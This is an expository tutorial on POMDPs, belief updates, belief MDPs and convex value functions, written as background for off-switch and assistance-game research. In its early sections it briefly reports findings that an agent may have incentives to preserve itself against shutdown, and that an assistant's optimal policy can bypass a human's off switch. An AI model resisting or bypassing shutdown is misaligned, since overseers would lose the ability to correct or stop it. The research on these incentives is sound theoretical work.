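# Partially observable Markov decision processes and belief states: the theory needed to read off-switch and assistance-game results

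## Hidden information in models of assistance and shutdown

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a series of choices without seeing everything those choices depend on. The control theorist Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965. Operations researchers developed it, and AI researchers later adopted it for planning and for robots that can't be certain of their location. Researchers now usually use it to study when an AI assistant that does not know what a person wants will learn it, ask about it, or let the person switch the assistant off.

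*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the learning problem as a game in which a human and a robot both earn the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what that reward is. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), by the same four researchers, models shutdown. Its robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch. Nobody programs either robot to ask questions or to respect the switch. If those behaviours appear, they follow from the robot's uncertainty about the reward, so they depend on exactly which information is hidden and from whom.

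### Markov decision processes

The simplest case is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the agent always sees the full state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four items:

- S, the set of states of the world;
- A, the set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability of ending in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
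- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s.

The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on the earlier history. This is the Markov property. Problems with no fixed end also have a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the process stops after any given step.

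A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state on. The best achievable value, V, satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · V(s′) ], where the sum is over all next states s′.

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. A policy that chooses the action maximising this sum in every state is optimal, and Ronald Howard showed that a single such policy is best from every starting state.

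Take an assistant that runs a coffee machine, which is either working or jammed. Brewing on a working machine earns 10 and jams it half the time. Brewing on a jammed machine earns nothing and leaves it jammed. Cleaning earns nothing and always leaves the machine working. Let γ be 0.5, which is much lower than usual but keeps the arithmetic easy. If the assistant brews when the machine works and cleans when it is jammed, the two values are:

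V(working) = 10 + 0.5 × [0.5 × V(working) + 0.5 × V(jammed)]

V(jammed) = 0 + 0.5 × V(working)

The solution is 16 for working and 8 for jammed. The policy is optimal because the other action gives a lower value in each state. Cleaning a working machine gives 0.5 × 16 = 8, which is less than 16, and brewing on a jammed one gives 0.5 × 8 = 4, which is less than 8. These values therefore solve the Bellman equation.

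### Why the person's goal does not fit

The example assumed that a cup of coffee is worth 10. Suppose instead that the person wants coffee with probability 0.6 and tea with probability 0.4, and that the right drink is worth 10 and the wrong one −10. An MDP has a single reward function, so the obvious approach is to average the rewards over the two preferences. Coffee is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and tea is worth −2.

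Averaging over reward functions does no harm if the assistant can never learn more about what the person wants. "The Off-Switch Game" notes that an MDP agent behaves the same way whether it holds a distribution over reward functions or only the average of that distribution. But people give evidence about what they want all the time, such as when they reach for the teabags, complain, or go for the off switch. An assistant that has already averaged can't use this evidence, because nothing the person does can change the 2 and the −2. "The Off-Switch Game" argues that an agent that does not treat being switched off as evidence against its own estimate is likely to have an incentive either to preserve itself or to switch itself off.

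### The POMDP

The POMDP keeps the four items of the MDP and adds two:

- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The full tuple is ⟨S, A, T, R, Ω, O⟩, again with a discount factor. The agent never sees s itself, and many states may produce the same observation. A robot that chose its action from its latest observation alone would, in the office building that Kaelbling and colleagues describe, do the same thing in every corridor that looks alike. A good policy therefore has to use the history of actions and observations, or some summary of it. The standard summary is the belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything the agent has seen and done. (Treating beliefs as states turns the POMDP into a fully observed MDP, the belief MDP.)

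The model treats actions that gather information like any other actions. Asking a question, for example, takes some time and leads to an observation, so one can calculate whether an assistant should ask.

A model can include a person's goal by making it part of the hidden state. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) does this with a model called a hidden-goal MDP. Each state consists of a world state, which the assistant sees, and a goal, which it does not. The goal stays fixed for the whole episode, and the person's actions are observations that provide evidence about it. A hidden-goal MDP can also be pictured as a collection of ordinary MDPs, one per goal, all with the same world states. The assistant spends the episode in one of them without knowing which.

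In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the goal is a reward parameter, θ, and the reward depends on θ, the state and both players' actions. The number of possible values of θ varies widely. In the cooking example from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018), θ is either a sandwich or tomato soup. In *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025), θ is the plan of a house in a Minecraft-like world, with more than 10^400 possibilities. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task θ could be the set of tests the finished code has to pass.

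The reward is usually not an observation in these models. The robot of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues earns reward at every step, but its policy can use only past states and actions. If the policy could also use rewards, the robot could often work out θ from the first one. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the assistant does see the reward after each round, but the person's preference may change from one round to the next.

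### What is hidden, and from whom

The definition of a POMDP allows the hidden part of the state to contain any kind of information. In models of assistance and shutdown, it is the state of the world, the person's goal, or what another player knows.

The classical case is uncertainty about the world. The office robot may be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. It is the only agent, so nobody else's knowledge matters.

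When the person's goal is hidden, only the assistant is uncertain. This is the case in the hidden-goal MDP, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (now more often called the assistance game) and the original off-switch game, where the hidden quantity is U_a, the value to the human of the robot's proposed action. In the two games, the human knows her own goal and sees the world. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) point out in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that both players also start from the same prior, so she can work out what the robot believes.

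POMDPs and assistance games differ mainly in whether the human responds to the assistant's plans. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen example, if the person picks ingredients by looking only at her recipe and at what is already prepared, she is part of the environment, and the robot faces a POMDP. If she also considers what the robot will conclude from her choice, her behaviour depends on the robot's plan, so she is a second player and the problem is a game. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) instead distinguishes the models by what is uncertain, with POMDPs handling uncertainty about the world but not about the task, and assistance games adding the task. That distinction is too strict mathematically, since Fern and colleagues put the task into the state and got a POMDP.

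In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) model cases where the human and the assistant can both have private information. In one example, an assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which of two operating system versions is running, and the assistant has inspected the code and knows which version it fits. Each therefore has to reason about what the other may have seen. Garber and colleagues built this model because the original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the assistant knows. They find that without this assumption, the assistant's best policy sometimes bypasses the switch, even when the human is perfectly rational.

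*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) defines the general version over many steps. The human and the assistant each receive their own observations, and still only the human knows θ. So both players can be uncertain about the world and about what the other has observed, and the assistant is also uncertain about the goal. Such models are Dec-POMDPs, in which several decision makers share one reward but have different information.

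Hidden information can also be lopsided. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), the assistant sees the whole task environment and the user's actions, but not the user's beliefs or cognitive limits. The user may be wrong about the environment, and the assistant has to infer the mistake from the user's behaviour.

### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

All of these models need a rule for learning from an observation. The prior is the probability the assistant gives to each goal beforehand. The likelihood is the probability of the observed action if a given goal were the true one. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the probability of each goal afterwards:

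P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

The denominator is the sum of likelihood times prior over all goals, and it makes the posterior add up to 1.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example small enough to work by hand. A person and a robot are building one of two block shapes, θ₁ or θ₂, and two blocks already stand in a column. If the goal is θ₁, the person's only good move is to place a block at the side. If it is θ₂, placing one on top is equally good. The robot assumes that the person acts as if working alone, always makes a good move, and chooses at random when two moves are equally good. Suppose the robot's prior is 0.25 for θ₁ and 0.75 for θ₂, and the person places a block at the side.

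| Goal | Prior | Likelihood of a side block | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.625 = 0.4 |
| θ₂ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 / 0.625 = 0.6 |

The side block raises the probability of θ₁, but θ₂ remains more likely, so the robot completes θ₂. A block on top would have been worse for a person who wants θ₁, because it has zero likelihood under θ₁ and would rule that shape out. She therefore cannot get her shape from this robot with either move, and the same is true whenever the prior on θ₁ is below one third.

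The robot expects a side block with probability 0.625 and a top block with probability 0.375. Weighted by these probabilities, the two possible posteriors for θ₁ average to 0.625 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0 = 0.25, which is the prior. The average posterior always equals the prior, so an agent can expect an observation to change its belief without expecting the probability it assigns to θ₁ to rise or fall on average.

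Suppose the prior stays the same, but the robot now assumes that a person who wants θ₂ will put the block on top, because a side block might mislead it. The likelihood of a side block under θ₂ drops to 0, so seeing one gives θ₁ a posterior of 1. The likelihood depends on an assumption about how people behave, and if that assumption is false, the robot can become certain of the wrong goal.

### Notation

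The papers use different letters for the same things.

| | Kaelbling and colleagues | Fern and colleagues | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, CIRL game | Malik and colleagues | Emmons and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World state | s | s | s | x | s |
| Person's goal | – | g | θ | θ | θ |
| Person | – | "agent", actions A | H | H | H |
| Assistant | "agent", actions A | "assistant", actions A′ | R | R | A |
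| Observation set | Ω | world states and the person's actions | world states and both players' actions | Z | Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ |

Some of these symbols have more than one meaning. R often stands for both the robot and the reward function. In Malik and colleagues, s is the pair (x, θ), so it includes the goal. Garber and colleagues use H, A and Ω but have no separate θ, and their state S contains whatever fixes the payoff. The most confusing symbol is β, which several papers use to set how often the modelled human makes mistakes. A larger β means a more rational human in Malik and colleagues and in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, but a less rational one in the off-switch paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, where β = 0 means perfect rationality.

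The models also differ in the order of moves. The players move at the same time in the CIRL game and take turns in the hidden-goal MDP. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the human move first in each step, so the robot can use her latest action when choosing its own. In the off-switch game the robot moves first, so it hasn't seen the human do anything when it decides whether to wait.

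## Belief states and the belief MDP

The robot in the block-building example updated its probabilities once, and the person's goal stayed fixed. An agent in a POMDP usually has to update them many times, and its actions may change the hidden state. Its belief state, b, assigns each hidden state s a probability b(s).

### The belief update

Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and observes o. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the world is now in state s′ is

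P(s′ | b, a, o) = P(o | s′, a, b) · P(s′ | b, a) / P(o | b, a).

Both factors in the numerator simplify. Given s′ and a, the old belief makes no difference to the observation, so P(o | s′, a, b) is just O(s′, a, o). And since the world may have reached s′ from any earlier state, P(s′ | b, a) is the sum of T(s, a, s′) · b(s) over all those states. The result is the belief update:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · [ Σ T(s, a, s′) · b(s) ] / P(o | b, a), where the sum is over all previous states s.

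The denominator is again the numerator summed over every s′, and it equals the probability the agent assigned to o before observing it.

This means moving the probabilities according to T and then reweighting them according to O. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four cells, numbered from west to east. Cell 3 is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the opposite way, except that the robot stays put if the move would take it past the end of the row. The robot starts with probability 1/3 on each of cells 1, 2 and 4, and tries to go east. After the move but before it looks, its probabilities for the four cells are 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. It does not see the goal, so it sets cell 3 to zero and divides the others by the remaining 0.667, which gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries east again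 and still does not see the goal, the probability of cell 4 rises to 0.736, even though the observation is the same, because the robot also knows which way it tried to go.

### Tea or coffee

A smaller problem is enough to explain most of the theory. A person wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant assigns probability p to coffee. The assistant can serve coffee, serve tea or ask. Serving the right drink gives a reward of 10, serving the wrong one gives −10, and serving either ends the episode. Asking gives a reward of −1, and the person's answer is correct 80% of the time. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

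The person's preference does not change, so the belief update involves only the reweighting step. After the answer "coffee", the new probability of coffee is 0.8p / [0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)]. After "tea", it is 0.2p / [0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)].

| p before | Answer | Calculation | p after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | coffee | 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | coffee | 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | tea | 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24) | 0.37 |

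The pattern is easier to see in odds, the probability of coffee divided by the probability of tea. Each "coffee" multiplies the odds by 4 and each "tea" divides them by 4. The order of the answers therefore doesn't affect the final odds, and a "coffee" followed by a "tea" returns the odds to their earlier value.

The second "coffee" counts as much as the first because the errors are independent under O. If the person mumbles and the assistant mishears the same word each time, repeating the question adds very little information. To model that, the hidden state would have to include the mumbling.

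### Why the belief is enough

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that keeps all the information needed to choose optimally. To show that the belief is a sufficient statistic, let h be the agent's complete history of actions and observations, so that b(s) = P(s | h).

The agent chooses its action using only h, plus perhaps a coin flip. Its choice therefore carries no extra information about the hidden state, and P(s | h, a) is still b(s). (A person's actions do carry such information, because they depend on the person's goal.) Three facts follow:

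- The expected reward is Σ R(s, a) · b(s), because the reward depends only on s and a.
- The probability of observing o is Σ O(s′, a, o) · T(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over both s and s′.
- The next belief depends only on b, a and o, as the update formula shows.

These expressions depend on h only through b. We still need to show that the best achievable value also depends only on b, which we do by working backwards from the end.

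With one step left, the best achievable value is the highest expected reward of any action, which depends only on the current belief b. Suppose the best achievable value with k steps left also depends only on the belief. With k + 1 steps left, an action is worth its expected reward plus γ times the expected value of the next belief. For each action, b determines the expected reward, the probability of each observation and the belief that follows each observation. So the best value with k + 1 steps left also depends only on b, and by induction this holds for any finite number of steps.

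If the process has no fixed end and γ is below 1, rewards after step k can change the total discounted reward by at most γ^k · M / (1 − γ), where M is the largest absolute value a reward can take. This bound shrinks to zero as k grows, so the finite-horizon result still holds. An agent that remembers its whole history can't do better than one that remembers only its belief and acts optimally on it.

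### The belief MDP

Since the belief is all the agent needs, it can serve as the state of the belief MDP. The agent always sees this state, because it computes the belief itself. The parts of the belief MDP are:

- the states, which are all the probability distributions over S;
- the actions, which are the same as before;
- the reward ρ(b, a) = Σ R(s, a) · b(s);
- the transition probability from b to b′ under action a, which is the total probability of the observations that turn b into b′.

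The Bellman equation becomes

V(b) = max over a of [ ρ(b, a) + γ · Σ P(o | b, a) · V(b′) ], where the sum is over observations o, and b′ is the belief after taking action a and observing o.

In the drinks example, serving coffee has an expected reward of 20p − 10, serving tea 10 − 20p, and asking −1. When p = 0.7, serving coffee straight away is worth 4. If the assistant asks, it hears "coffee" with probability 0.62 and moves to p = 0.90, where serving coffee is worth 8.06. It hears "tea" with probability 0.38 and moves to p = 0.37, where serving tea is worth 2.63. Asking once and then serving the likelier drink is therefore worth −1 + 0.62 × 8.06 + 0.38 × 2.63 = 5. The assistant should ask, because this is more than the 4 it would get by serving coffee straight away.

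Kaelbling and colleagues argue that the reward ρ is the true expected reward, because a belief computed from a correct model gives the true probabilities of the states. The agent therefore doesn't earn reward just for believing that things are going well, though it may seem to.

The reduction goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik's *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973) also wrote the best achievable payoff as a function of the current state probabilities, and Sondik treated the infinite-horizon case in 1978. Yuškevič's *Reduction of a Markov decision model with incomplete information* (1976) extended the reduction to a much broader class of state and action spaces, including continuous ones.

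Reducing a POMDP to a belief MDP makes the state space continuous. With two hidden states the belief is a number between 0 and 1, with three it is a point in a triangle, and with n it takes n − 1 numbers. The coffee machine in the previous section had two states and so two equations to solve, but the drinks example has one equation for every p between 0 and 1. Only some of these beliefs can occur from a given start. An assistant that starts at 0.5 can reach 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98, their mirror images on the tea side, and so on, but it cannot reach 0.6. In most problems, though, the number of reachable beliefs grows exponentially with the number of steps. Exact methods are still possible because a finite-horizon value function consists of finitely many linear pieces, each given by an alpha vector.

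### What the agent has to know

The agent needs T, O and a prior over the initial state to compute its belief, but it often has none of them. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) deals with a case where the agent must learn all three from experience. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) points out that many approximate planning methods also need them, or at least a simulator.

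Suppose the person's answers are right only 60% of the time, but the assistant's observation model assumes 80%. After two "coffee" answers, the assistant assigns probability 0.94 to the person wanting coffee and expects a reward of 8.8 for serving it. The correct probability is 0.69, which gives an expected reward of only 3.8. Because ρ is no longer the true expected reward, solving the belief MDP is no longer guaranteed to give optimal behaviour.

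A wrong prior matters less as the agent collects more evidence. Suppose one in five people wants coffee, but the assistant starts with a belief of 0.5. Its odds are then always four times too high, as if it had heard one extra "coffee". Twenty answers would outweigh this error. But each question reduces the assistant's reward, so it stops asking once it is confident enough, and it may well serve the drink while the error still matters.

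A prior of zero is worse, because no evidence can correct it. An assistant that starts with p = 1 stays at p = 1 however often the person says "tea", since the update multiplies the prior probability of tea, which is 0. The same happens to any possibility that the designer leaves out of the state space. If the person wants water, the assistant can go on asking about tea and coffee without ever finding out. (Wrong priors also matter for results about shutdown over many steps.)

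### Other kinds of memory

An agent can use other summaries of its past, such as the full history, which is sufficient but keeps growing. After ten questions there are 1,024 possible sequences of answers but only 11 possible beliefs.

A point estimate keeps only the most probable state, which is too little even in the drinks example. The estimate is "coffee" at both p = 0.51 and p = 0.94, so an assistant with only the estimate can't tell the two cases apart. But serving coffee is worth 0.2 in the first case and 8.8 in the second. The assistant should ask at 0.51, whereas at 0.94 one more question could not change the choice of drink, because an answer of "tea" would only lower p to 0.8.

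Deep reinforcement learning systems often use a stack of the last few frames. This works only when older observations soon stop mattering, for instance because the hidden state changes quickly. If the assistant starts at 0.5 and the person says "coffee" six times and then "tea", the correct belief that they want coffee is 0.999. An assistant that remembers only the last two answers would still be at 0.5.

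A recurrent network updates its memory m from the latest action and observation: m′ = f(m, a, o). The belief update has the same form, but f is learned in training rather than derived from T and O. The memory can contain whatever helped to raise the reward, which may be less information than the belief holds or much more. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring such a learned summary, which is that exact beliefs require too much computation.

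### Beliefs in trained networks

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts (2022) trained recurrent networks to estimate the value of actions and tested whether they nevertheless ended up with something like a belief. As the networks learned, their memory shared more information with beliefs about variables that mattered for the task, and less with beliefs about other variables. Agents also earned more reward when their networks could match the belief more closely.

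A match of this kind is weaker evidence than it looks, because even an untrained recurrent network can carry a messy record of the whole history, and a powerful enough decoder can compute the belief from that record. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, found that in one task they could recover the exact belief fairly well from the memory of such an untrained network. So they also tried to predict the network's memory from the belief, which should also work if the memory holds only the belief.

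It worked badly for networks trained on reward alone, even when they earned close to the best possible return. Networks that also learned to predict the next observation and reward came much closer to the belief. The difference affected behaviour mainly in tasks where the agent has to gather information. In one, ten arms pay out money and an eleventh pays almost nothing but reveals which of the ten is best. The reward-only agent learned to pull the eleventh arm but did not consistently use what it revealed, while the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. Kuo and colleagues also used the Tiger problem, which resembles the drinks example but has harsher penalties, with a reward of −100 for a wrong guess and −1 for listening. They trained both agents on a version where the tiger moves and listening is 70% accurate, then tested them at 80% accuracy. The predictive agent scored about −16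 and the reward-only agent about −26.

Language models differ because they train on text rather than on a particular POMDP. Researchers test them on hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions or rewards. At each step, a hidden state changes at random and emits a symbol. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that small transformers trained on these symbols encode the belief linearly in their activations.

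In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models that had no special training for the task. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models and fitted a linear map from its activations to the exact belief. At the best layer, the map explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief, but almost none when they shuffled the beliefs. When they replaced the belief in the activations with a different one, the model's next prediction moved towards what the new belief implied.

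Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) could also read off the belief in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, but they doubt that language models compute it step by step. In one model, OLMo-2-1B, the belief was easy to decode, yet replacing the activations did not steer the prediction. In the model they studied most closely, the summary that most influenced predictions was a weighted record of the last few symbols. They conclude that language models approximate the right answer from a short window, much like a stack of frames, even where a longer memory would improve predictions.

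Some of Balcells and colleagues' results fit this view. Their main model typically predicted about as well as a method that uses only the last three to five symbols, although its activations contained enough information to do better. They also leave open whether the belief affects anything beyond the next symbol. This question matters more for planning, because an agent deciding whether to ask has to look further ahead than that.

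*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to an assistance problem. In each of five rounds, a language model recommends one of three flights to a user whose preferences it does not know, then sees which flight the user wanted. One copy of the model was trained on the recommendations of an exact Bayesian assistant, and another on the flights that users preferred. The first copy agreed with the exact Bayesian assistant 84% of the time, and the second 69%.

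Tsvilodub and colleagues then inserted a different belief about the user into each copy. The Bayesian copy's recommendations mostly changed when they should have, but the other copy's followed the new belief hardly better than chance. When the researchers decoded each copy's belief and calculated the best flight directly from it, agreement rose by nine percentage points for the other copy and two for the Bayesian copy. The other copy had therefore learned some of what the user liked without using all of it. Nothing in the task corresponds to asking the user a question, because the user reveals the same choice whatever the model recommends.

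An agent that can ask needs to track how uncertain it is, and training can remove that information. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) compared several ways of feeding an approximate belief into a policy network on eight tasks. The encodings that allowed the most accurate reconstruction of the belief were not always the best for choosing actions. Pretraining an encoding for a specific task often helped a lot, but it could do harm when it discarded the uncertainty the agent needed to decide whether to gather information.

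## Why the value function is convex

If the assistant in the drinks example may ask at most one question, it has three sensible options: serve coffee, serve tea, or ask and serve whatever the person names. The value of each option plotted against p is a straight line, and the best achievable value at any p is the highest of the three lines at that point. Every POMDP with a fixed number of steps and finitely many states, actions and observations has a value function of this kind, though usually with more pieces.

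### Conditional plans and alpha vectors

A conditional plan consists of an action to take now and a further plan for each observation that may follow. Kaelbling and colleagues call it a policy tree. In Malik and colleagues' kitchen, one plan for the robot is to prepare meat and then watch the human. If she prepares bread, the robot adds a second slice. If she prepares tomatoes, the robot prepares more tomatoes, and if she prepares meat, the robot does nothing.

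A plan has a definite expected reward in each hidden state, and the list of these rewards is its alpha vector. If the plan starts with action a and continues with the plan whose vector is α_o after observation o, then

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ T(s, a, s′) · O(s′, a, o) · α_o(s′), where the sum is over next states s′ and observations o.

In the drinks example, serving coffee has the vector (10, −10) and serving tea has (−10, 10), where the first entry is for the coffee state and the second is for the tea state. An assistant that asks once and obeys the answer serves the right drink with probability 0.8 in either state, so this plan earns −1 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 5 in both and has the vector (5, 5).

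The agent doesn't know the state, so the value of a plan at belief b is the average of the plan's alpha vector weighted by b, Σ b(s) · α(s). This value is linear in b because the plan's instructions depend only on observations, so the agent can follow the plan to the end without updating its belief.

| Plan | Alpha vector | Value at p | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve coffee | (10, −10) | 20p − 10 | p is above 0.75 |
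| Serve tea | (−10, 10) | 10 − 20p | p is below 0.25 |
| Ask once and obey | (5, 5) | 5 | p is between 0.25 and 0.75 |

With a fixed number of steps there are finitely many plans, though the number grows very fast with the horizon. The agent picks the best one for its current belief, so V(b) is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. Such a function is piecewise linear, and it is also convex, which means that for any beliefs b and c and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

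V(λb + (1 − λ)c) ≤ λV(b) + (1 − λ)V(c).

To see why, take the plan that is best at the mixed belief on the left. Its value there is the weighted average of its values at b and c, and V is at least as high as the plan's value at both b and c. Smallwood and Sondik published the result in 1973 in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. Authors who minimise costs instead of maximising rewards call the same property concavity.

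Many plans are never best. Asking and then serving coffee whatever the answer has the vector (9, −11), which is worse in both states than serving coffee straight away. A plan can also be never best even when no single other plan is better in both states. If asking reduced the reward by 7 instead of 1, asking and obeying would have the vector (−1, −1). This is better than serving coffee if the person wants tea, and better than serving tea if they want coffee. But at every p, serving one of the two drinks is worth at least 0, so the assistant should never ask.

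### Proof by induction

Backward induction also proves the result. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Krishnamurthy, 2015) stresses this proof because it constructs the value function explicitly, and exact algorithms use the same construction.

With one step left, V₁(b) is the maximum over actions of Σ R(s, a) · b(s). This is a maximum of finitely many linear functions, with one alpha vector per action.

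Now suppose that V_k is the maximum of b · α over a finite set of vectors Γ_k, where b · α is short for Σ b(s) · α(s). The Bellman equation for k + 1 steps contains the term P(o | b, a) · V_k(b′) for each observation. The new belief b′ is not linear in b, because the belief update divides by P(o | b, a). But the Bellman equation multiplies by the same probability, so the two cancel:

P(o | b, a) · V_k(b′) = max over α in Γ_k of Σ α(s′) · O(s′, a, o) · T(s, a, s′) · b(s), summed over s and s′.

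For each α, the right-hand side is linear in b. The agent can choose a different α after each observation, so the sum over observations equals the largest sum obtainable by assigning one vector from Γ_k to each observation. Each assignment gives a linear function of b, and adding the immediate reward keeps it linear. Taking the best action only adds more of these functions to the maximum. V_{k+1} is therefore also a maximum of finitely many linear functions, which completes the induction. The alpha vector formula above gives the vectors for these functions.

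Applying the step once more gives the value function when the assistant may ask two questions. One new plan is to ask, serve coffee if the answer is "coffee", and ask again and obey if the answer is "tea". Its value is −1 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 8 if the person wants coffee and −1 − 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 1 if they want tea. Its vector is therefore (8, 1), and the mirror-image plan has (1, 8). The value function now has five pieces instead of three, and asking is best for p between about 0.15 and 0.85. Being able to ask a second question makes the first worth asking at some beliefs where a single question would not be.

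### Problems with no fixed end

With discounting and no fixed end, V is the limit of the finite-horizon functions V_k. Each V_k is convex, and the convexity inequality still holds in the limit, so V is convex too. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (2020) uses the same argument for a problem without discounting, where the value is the highest probability of ever reaching a bad state.

With an infinite horizon there are infinitely many plans, so V may not have finitely many pieces. The maximum of infinitely many lines can be a smooth curve, as an upward-opening parabola is the maximum of its tangents. Hansen, in *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs*, credits Sondik with showing that the infinite-horizon value function is sometimes piecewise linear, and that when it isn't, a piecewise linear function can approximate it as closely as one likes. Sondik's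 *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) identified a class of "finitely transient" policies whose values are piecewise linear.

The value function in the drinks example remains piecewise linear even if the assistant may ask as often as it likes. The example has no discounting, but the penalty for each question keeps the assistant from asking forever. The value function has seven pieces, two for serving a drink at once and five for different rules about when to stop asking. At p = 0.5, the best rule is to ask until one drink is two answers ahead, which gives a value of 5.88.

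That rule needs only a counter, so a machine with a few internal states can follow it without computing probabilities. Hansen calls such a machine a finite-state controller and notes that an optimal one always exists if V is piecewise linear, but may not exist otherwise.

In practice, a finite number of pieces is enough. Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, proved that for any tolerance, some value function with finitely many linear pieces is within that tolerance of the optimum. By the error bound in the previous section, if γ is 0.9 and no reward exceeds 10 in absolute value, planning 66 steps ahead gives the value to within 0.1.

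### The value of information

Convexity implies that a free signal can't lower the expected reward of an agent that uses it correctly. Suppose the agent has belief b and is about to see a signal. It will see o with probability P(o), and its belief will then be b_o. As in the block-building example, the average posterior equals the prior, so Σ P(o) · b_o = b. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average:

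Σ P(o) · V(b_o) ≥ V(Σ P(o) · b_o) = V(b).

The left side is the expected value with the signal, and the right side is the value without it. The difference is the value of information, which cannot be negative because the agent could ignore the signal and follow its original plan.

Suppose the assistant must serve a drink now, but can first get one free answer that is right 80% of the time.

| p | Value of the best drink now | Expected value after a free answer | Value of the answer |
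|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Information is valuable only if it might change what the agent does. At p = 0.9, the assistant serves coffee whatever the answer, so the answer has no value. Every possible posterior lies on the same linear piece of V, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality.

Kaelbling and colleagues point out that information is worth gathering only if its value exceeds the reward given up to get it. For p between 0.2 and 0.8, the value of the answer is 6 minus the value of the best drink now. This is more than 1, the reward given up by asking a question, exactly when p is between 0.25 and 0.75, which is the same interval the alpha vectors gave.

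### More and less informative signals

If an agent can choose between two signals and one is a noisy copy of the other, the original is at least as good for any purpose. For example, an agent with a yes-or-no answer that is 80% reliable can make it 60% reliable by flipping it at random a third of the time. The chance of a correct answer is then 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6. The agent can't gain by adding this noise.

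Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. Renou and Venel (2024), in *Comparing Experiments in Discounted Problems*, give a modern statement. Let f(x | θ) and g(y | θ) be the probabilities of the two signals' outcomes in state θ. Then f is at least as valuable as g in every decision problem if and only if there are probabilities γ(y | x) such that

g(y | θ) = Σ γ(y | x) · f(x | θ) for every y and θ, where the sum is over x.

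Here γ describes the added noise, not discounting. The noise may depend on the outcome x but not on the state. Another equivalent condition is that every convex function of the posterior has at least as high an average under f as under g. Since every value function is convex, this connects the theorem to Jensen's inequality.

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell used that inequality to prove that adding noise never helps, but could prove the converse only for two states. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he gave a general proof and credited Sherman and Stein with the case of finitely many outcomes.

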